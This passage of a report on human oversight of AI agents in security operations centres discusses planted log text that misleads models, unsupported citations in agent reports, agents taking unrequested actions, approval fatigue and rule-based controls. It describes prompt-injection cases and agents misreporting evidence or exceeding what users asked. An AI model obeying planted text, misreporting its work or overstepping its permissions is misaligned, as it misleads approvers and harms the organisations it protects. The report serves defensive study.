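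Old data can also be mistaken for the result of a fresh check. In one demonstration by Sun and colleagues, connection tests had passed by reusing a stored response, without contacting the service. A lookup in a database of known threats could fail in the same way, so the screen should show when the software fetched each result.

### Displaying what the attacker wrote

Planted text can deceive a person too. Breitinger and colleagues point out that a model may take "this file has been verified irrelevant" as an instruction, while a human examiner reads it as a claim to check. But an analyst will check the claim only if the screen shows that an outsider could have written it.

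Suppose someone enters a user name that contains a line break followed by text formatted like an entry from the organisation's change-approval system. A screen that prints the user name unaltered will show two log entries, and the second will look official.

Some characters alter how text is displayed. Control codes, which text consoles use to move the cursor and set colours, can overwrite text already on the screen. A right-to-left override reverses the displayed order of the letters after it, so a program whose name ends in ".exe" can seem to end in ".pdf". Letters from different alphabets can look identical, so an intruder can create an account that appears to belong to a colleague.

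Breitinger and colleagues call it a "perception gap" when people, software tools and models perceive the same evidence differently. The table adapts some of their examples. In each one, a person views the document normally and a model receives only text.

| Planted text | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Sees it | Reads it |
| White text on a white page | Misses it | Reads it |
| Text inside a picture | Sees it | Never receives it |
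| Lookalike letters | Misses the difference | May or may not detect the difference |

Literal rendering, the escaping that Pandey and Bhujang recommend, partly solves this problem. The screen shows a line break as "[line break]" and a text-direction override as its character code, and it marks letters from an unexpected alphabet. It doesn't load pictures, apply colours or turn addresses into links. For emails and documents, it should also show the extracted text that the model received, because the normal view hides white text on a white background.

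The screen also has to make field boundaries clear. It can draw a box around each stored value and put the field's name and length outside the box, as in "Account name, 120 characters". The reader can then see that the forged entry is part of the account name. This works only if the log system kept the field whole. If a collector splits its input at line breaks, the forged entry becomes a separate record before it reaches the screen, and no display can restore it to the account name.

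### A sensor the attacker doesn't control

An accurately displayed lie is still a lie. To test it, the approver needs evidence that the person who wrote it couldn't also change.

One of Breitinger and colleagues' experiments shows the value of a second kind of evidence. They created a disk image containing two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note that identified the animals as triceratopses. The note was made to look like the output of an automated classifier. The model's tools returned every file as text, so it couldn't view the photographs. When asked about rhinoceros pictures, it replied that there were none and cited the note. When the researchers let models view the pictures, one of the two they tried rejected the note because it contradicted the images. The researchers used small local models for these demonstrations, and the larger models they tested were misled by such notes less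 often.

For a failed logon, the second source might be a firewall that recorded where the connection came from. An intruder who controls a laptop can change what the laptop reports, but would have to break into the firewall to change its log.

The two sources must also have observed the event separately. If an alert copies the workstation name from the logon event, the approver has two records naming LEET, but both come from one observation of a name the sender supplied. Grouping records on the screen by the system that first recorded the value can prevent this confusion.

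A firewall records only the traffic that passes through it, so a missing entry may mean that the connection took another route. A network record can show that a connection happened but not that anyone authorised it, so the approver still needs a ticket or a telephone call to check a claim of authorised maintenance. This advice follows ordinary investigative practice, and nobody appears to have measured how much it improves approval decisions.

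### Links that don't support the claim

A link can lead to a genuine record that doesn't support the sentence beside it. Measurements from 2026 suggest that models often produce such links, although most of the evidence comes from web research.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write reports with citations and then compared each claim with the page it cited. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims. A reader who checked only that a link led to a relevant page would often have missed that the page didn't support the claim.

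When Onweller and colleagues allowed longer research by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still worked. A long list of citations therefore doesn't show that a report is well supported.

These figures may overstate the problem. A language model judged the claims, and the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some the citation may not have been meant to cover. Newer models may also do better.

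Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, worked with material closer to a SOC's. They gave three models the same evidence from an Android phone and checked the resulting reports claim by claim. All three reports contained all 27 facts that they should have contained. The citations varied much more:

| Model | Valid citations | Citations required |
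|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 168 | 189 |
| Qwen3-235B | 145 | 189 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 135 |

An approver who found the facts correct would have had no reason to suspect the citations. Some of the invalid citations may have referred to the right evidence by the wrong label, which would waste an approver's time but not necessarily mislead them.

In a second case, Das and colleagues supplied technical records that, under their rules, justified no findings. The models still made 48 factual claims, 38 of them unsupported. Each model wrote only one report per case, so the numbers are rough. The behaviour still matters for closures, where the right answer is often that the records don't settle the question.

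Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced where such errors begin in systems that pass information between several agents. Components that summarised or took excerpts from one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9 to 14.9 per cent of the outputs sampled. A component that summarised all of a search's results together made mistakes in 62 per cent. They then told the agent that writes the final report not to use uncited information, and replaced another agent's notes with the original excerpts. Together, these changes raised the share of claims supported by their citations by 5 per cent. A SOC with several agents could likewise pass the stored records along the chain instead of each agent's account of them.

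*Holmes* (2026), a design for investigating attacks that flood a network with traffic, requires each item of key evidence to include a word-for-word quotation from the supplied material, so a text search can expose an invented quotation. But a verdict that the attacker planted in the log would also pass that search. The approver has to judge whether a quotation supports the claim, and can reasonably do this for the two or three claims behind an action but not for every sentence of a long report.

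## Which decisions should wait for a person, and how many can one person check?

A decision should wait for a person when a mistake would do damage that is hard to undo or when nobody would notice it. Isolating a server by mistake can disrupt a whole company that depends on it, and a SOC can close the alert for a real attack and never find out. Software can usually isolate an ordinary laptop for a few minutes and let an analyst review the decision afterwards. One person can check several hundred requests a day if each takes under a minute, but only about 16 in an eight-hour shift if each needs a 30-minute investigation.

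### What each error costs

The cost of either error depends on how long it lasts:

cost = harm per hour × hours until somebody notices and fixes it

Wrongly isolating a laptop might stop one person working for an hour, but wrongly closing an alert about a real intrusion lets the intruder continue until another alert fires or the damage becomes obvious.

Some wrong containments are much worse than a lost hour. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* gives the example of an agent that isolates a domain controller, the server that checks logons for a whole organisation. In another example, an agent mistakes planned maintenance for an attack and stops a backup, losing data that reversing the action can't restore.

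The SOC can decide which containment actions need approval before any alert arrives, because the harm from a wrong containment depends mostly on the machine or account involved. The harm from closing an alert, however, depends on whether the attack is real, which the agent may have misjudged.

### Why gates usually leave closures out

Designers tend to decide which actions need approval by looking at their effect on a system, and closing an alert appears to have no effect. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint guidance that CISA and five partner agencies released in May, recommends human approval where the consequences of an error would be serious. Its examples are system resets, connections out of the network and deletion of critical records.

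The number of closures is a bigger obstacle. If one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, requiring a person to approve every closure would send almost every alert back to the analysts, and the agent would save them little work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) describes an imaginary SOC that gradually gains confidence in its AI's ability to suppress false positives, and presents this as a benefit.

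Closing an alert can wait for approval more easily than containment can. An attack may spread while a containment request is in the queue, which is a reason to contain without approval. A false alarm does no harm if it stays open until tomorrow, so the main reason to close it without approval is to save work.

### Checking closures without reviewing them all

A SOC could review a random sample of the alerts that an agent closes, but real attacks are rare and a small sample would miss most of them. Suppose the agent closes 10,000 alerts a day and one of them is a real attack. An analyst who checks 500 at random has a 5 per cent chance of seeing it.

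Random samples are also a weak test of the agent. If an analyst checks *n* closures and finds no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. Checking 3,000 closures without finding an error could therefore show that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. In this SOC, an agent that wrongly closed every real attack would still meet that standard.

The sample will catch more mistakes if software picks the closures most likely to be wrong, such as those that rest on a claim an outsider could have written, a search that found nothing, or a few records out of thousands. If such cases made up 5 per cent of closures but included half of the wrong ones, checking those 500 would give the analyst a 50 per cent chance of seeing the attack. The analyst should judge each case before seeing the agent's verdict, because false "harmless" verdicts misled so many of Bono's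 participants.

A SOC can also measure missed attacks directly by running harmless imitation attacks and counting how many the agent closes. If the agent closes none of 100, it probably misses fewer than 3 per cent of attacks like those, though the result is weak evidence about attacks the testers didn't think of.

A second reviewer, whether a person or a model, doubles the labour and helps only if it is working from the source records. It makes sense to save second reviews for the riskiest closures.

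Delayed closure needs the least labour. The software removes the alert from the queue but closes it only provisionally for, say, three days. If another alert involves the same machine or account during that time, the software reopens the first and shows the analyst both. An intruder who stays quiet or switches accounts would escape this check.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a similar holding area for coding agents that keeps their file changes separate until the user accepts or rejects them together. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded as often as without it (99 per cent) and interrupted users less. A SOC differs because an intruder can remain active during a provisional closure, while a file change does no harm in the holding area. No published experiment appears to have compared these ways of checking closures.

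### How many approvals fit in a day?

The number of requests one person can check is the time available divided by the time each check takes. The table applies this to 500 requests a day. The two shortest times are the Ledger study's medians for a conventional prompt and for a screen that shows the user's restriction and an event log. The five-minute check is an illustration, and 30 minutes is Google's figure for a typical manual analysis of an alert.

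| Time per request | Time for 500 requests | Requests checked in four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 16.3 seconds | 2.3 hours | 883 |
| 38.6 seconds | 5.4 hours | 373 |
| 5 minutes | 41.7 hours | 48 |
| 30 minutes | 250 hours | 8 |

Switching from the conventional prompt to the screen with the log would add about three hours to the day's work. Approvers who used that screen in the Ledger study also approved far fewer unsafe actions, so the extra time may be justified. But if a SOC has only one approver for 500 requests a day, that person would have almost no time for anything else.

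Even 5.4 hours is probably an underestimate for security work. The volunteers handled office tasks, and an analyst who has to compare several logs or call a colleague will take longer. Each volunteer also made only 12 decisions, so nobody knows whether they would have been as careful on their 400th.

### What too many requests do to people

Many users of coding agents stop reading approval requests. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, users had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, with some reports in both groups.

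Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts push people towards automatic approval, because some would otherwise face hundreds in a session. The reports fit that explanation but can't prove it. They are also a poor guide to how often approval fails, because people seldom file a report when a prompt works.

One remedy is to let people set rules in advance so that the agent asks less often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

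One group approved every action. In the second group, a model let some actions run and referred the rest to the user. The third group wrote four rules at the start, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approved every action | Model decided what to ask | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
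| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions that ran | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

People who wrote rules saw fewer requests than people who were asked to approve every action, but they let more unrequested actions through. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later. In this group, 148 unrequested actions ran, and users had approved 133 of them when asked.

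Yan's study doesn't show why this group approved more. People who chose "never" for a category saw no requests about it, so the requests went to people already more willing to consider such actions. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since a traveller might welcome an unrequested call to the airport. The session lasted about 11 minutes, which is too short to measure fatigue.

The result is still a warning for a SOC that plans to reduce approval fatigue with a policy. A rule such as "never isolate a domain controller automatically" spares the approver a request because it decides the case in advance, whereas "ask before isolating any machine" postpones the decision until the approver is asked.

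### Fixed rules in front of the approver

If an attacker can make an agent ask repeatedly, even a careful approver will eventually make a mistake. Suppose the approver wrongly accepts one harmful request in ten. After ten such requests, judged independently, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) used a simulation to compare a human approver with fixed rules that ran outside the model. The agent had 13 tasks and 12 tools. The strictest rules let it do only what its current task required. The software also tracked whether the agent had read untrusted material (taint tracking) and, if it had, sent more of its actions to the approver.

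A formula stood in for the human approver. Its chance of catching a harmful request began at 90 per cent, fell as harmless requests piled up, and fell by a further 7 per cent of its current value with each earlier attempt or request. The table shows the results when the attacker controlled the model completely and kept trying. Harm is scored from 0 to 10.

| Safeguard | Runs with a severe harmful action | Average harm |
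|---|---|---|
| Simulated approver and taint tracking | 100% | 10.00 |
| The same, plus a list of permitted tools | 54% | 5.92 |
| Strictest rules alone | 0% | 0.69 |
| Strictest rules, simulated approver and taint tracking | 0% | 0.26 |

The approver reduced harm only when fixed rules had already blocked the worst actions. Under the strictest rules, requiring approval only for severe actions did not reduce harm further, because the rules had already blocked all the harmful ones. The reduction came from reviewing permitted actions after the agent had read untrusted material.

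A cap on requests also helped. With no fixed rules, the simulated approver let through a severe action in every run. That fell to 17.3 per cent of runs when the software refused everything after the first request, but only to 97.8 per cent with a cap of eight requests. The cap of one also stopped about 4 per cent of legitimate tasks from finishing.

These figures depend on the assumptions about the approver, and no people took part. Aljumaily and colleagues tested the rules with two small open models from the Qwen2.5 family. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64 and 84 per cent of runs, and the strictest rules let 1.3 and 7.7 per cent succeed. The attacks were fixed texts, so an attacker who adapted them might succeed more often.

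In those tests, every attack that got past the strictest rules involved the same task, in which the agent put a false statement in a report it was allowed to write. Wrongly closing an alert is much the same, because an update the agent is allowed to make can be false.

A SOC should also be careful about copying the cap. Refusing an agent's request to send an email is safe, but refusing a request to contain a real attack lets the attack continue. An attacker could also create decoy alerts to use up the cap. After a set number of requests in one case, the software should pass the whole case to an analyst for investigation, without approving or refusing the next request.

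### Agent-Lock

Addington's Agent-Lock applies fixed rules to incident response. It is a program between the agent and the tools that carry out its actions, and it handles each request in three steps:

1. It removes text that looks like instructions from untrusted log fields and labels where each field came from.
2. It requires the agent to submit a structured request that names the target, the evidence and a way to undo the action.
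3. It checks the request against the SOC's rules and records, and then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person.

The records include the organisation's inventory, which ranks machines by importance, and its change-control system. A change ticket lists who approved the planned work, which systems it covers and what may happen during the maintenance window. The agent also has an "autonomy budget" that limits disruptive actions on each machine or account over a given period. If the agent proposes more than three medium-risk actions within a minute, they go to a person, even if the rules would have allowed each one separately.

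Agent-Lock always blocks the agent from disrupting the most important systems and treats any machine missing from the inventory as one of them. So even if an intruder has taken over a domain controller, a person has to decide what to do.

Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 artificial incidents, running each five times. Without it, a GPT-4 agent took harmful or incorrect actions in 14 per cent of the harmless cases and 22 per cent of those with planted text or false evidence against internal machines. With it, the agent took none, but successful responses to genuine threats fell from 98 to 94 per cent. The check on where evidence came from mattered most in the ten cases with planted instructions, where eight attacks succeeded without the check and none succeeded with it.

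These results are promising for a small test, but it covered only the rules and involved no human reviewers. The sample rule for checking evidence takes the source's name from the agent's own request, so an agent that named the wrong source might pass. Agent-Lock's policy table covers actions such as isolating machines, blocking addresses and revoking accounts, but not closing alerts.

### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

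The argument against waiting for a person is that an automated attack may finish before anyone reads the request. Carignan (2026), in *When Guardrails Break*, argues that relying only on people to respond is no longer viable. Carignan works for Darktrace, which sells automatic containment and benefits if customers agree. *The Authority Gap*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, goes further and says that people who review reasoning done at machine speed end up rubber-stamping it.

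An approver only has to check the few claims an action depends on, not everything the agent did, so the rubber-stamp argument is too broad. But the concern about delay is reasonable. Darktrace's blog cites earlier reports that some intruders using ARTEX, an automated attack tool, gained privileged access in under three hours. A containment request would wait three hours if 36 requests were ahead of it and each took five minutes to check.

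Carignan accepts that a poorly chosen response can do more damage than the attack, and recommends interrupting only the risky activity. Software might block one unusual connection or stop one data transfer while the rest of the machine keeps working, which gives an analyst time to investigate.

Whether to act first depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *D* the damage it would do while the request waited, and *W* the harm from a short containment that turned out to be wrong. Acting first is better when

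p × D > (1 − p) × W

Suppose an attack would cause 600 minutes of extra work if nobody stopped it at once. Isolating a laptop causes 15 minutes of lost work, so acting before a person checks makes sense if the chance of a real attack is above 2.4 per cent. If isolating a payroll server would cause 6,000 minutes of lost work, that chance would have to be above 91 per cent.

The model shouldn't supply *p* itself, because OpenSec's agents often contained something they should have left alone. The SOC should set fixed limits on which machines the software may isolate, for how long, and how many at once, since an attacker could otherwise trigger one short isolation after another.

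The SOC also has to decide what happens when the time runs out. Automatically releasing the machine limits the harm from a mistake but lets a real attack resume if the analyst is busy. Keeping an ordinary laptop isolated and alerting a second analyst is probably safer. Yan suggests a short countdown in which the user can cancel a reversible action, which might suit machines where even a brief interruption matters.

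The table shows one way to divide decisions using these costs. No published study appears to have tested this division in a SOC.

| Decision | When a person checks it |
|---|---|
| Block one connection for 15 minutes | Afterwards, before the block ends |
| Isolate an ordinary laptop | Afterwards, within a fixed time |
| Isolate a payroll server or domain controller | Before |
| Close an alert after all the SOC's standard searches have run | By sample, with delayed closure |
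| Close an alert because of a claim an outsider could have written | Before |
| Suppress a detection rule | Before, because it hides later alerts too |

### What governments require

Official guidance says more about when a person must approve than about what that person must see. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. It also tells organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Requests to delete logs should wait for a person.

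The joint guidance doesn't specify what an approval screen should contain. Its closest request is that agents show where key parts of their responses came from. An agent could meet that request with a list of links, without showing the approver any source records.

The Australian Signals Directorate's advice on cyber defence recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Closing an alert changes its state, so a strict reading would cover closures, though the advice doesn't make that explicit. The advice also warns of "oversight fatigue" and tells organisations to verify AI outputs against evidence. In a July notice about an OpenAI test in which models broke into another company's systems, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that people should be able to review agents' actions and reverse them where necessary.

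Singapore's framework for AI agents focuses more on the approver. IMDA, the country's digital regulator, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether human oversight still works. IMDA also advises organisations to keep approval requests "contextual and digestible", according to Conventus Law's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems*. A short summary could fit that description and still be false.

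Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make human oversight effective. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. These requirements give providers good reason to show approvers the evidence, but the article doesn't require source records on an approval screen.

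Most SOC agents probably fall outside Article 14. The Act lists safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its introductory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The obligations for listed systems don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed them by 16 months, according to the information site *Digital Omnibus on AI*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027.
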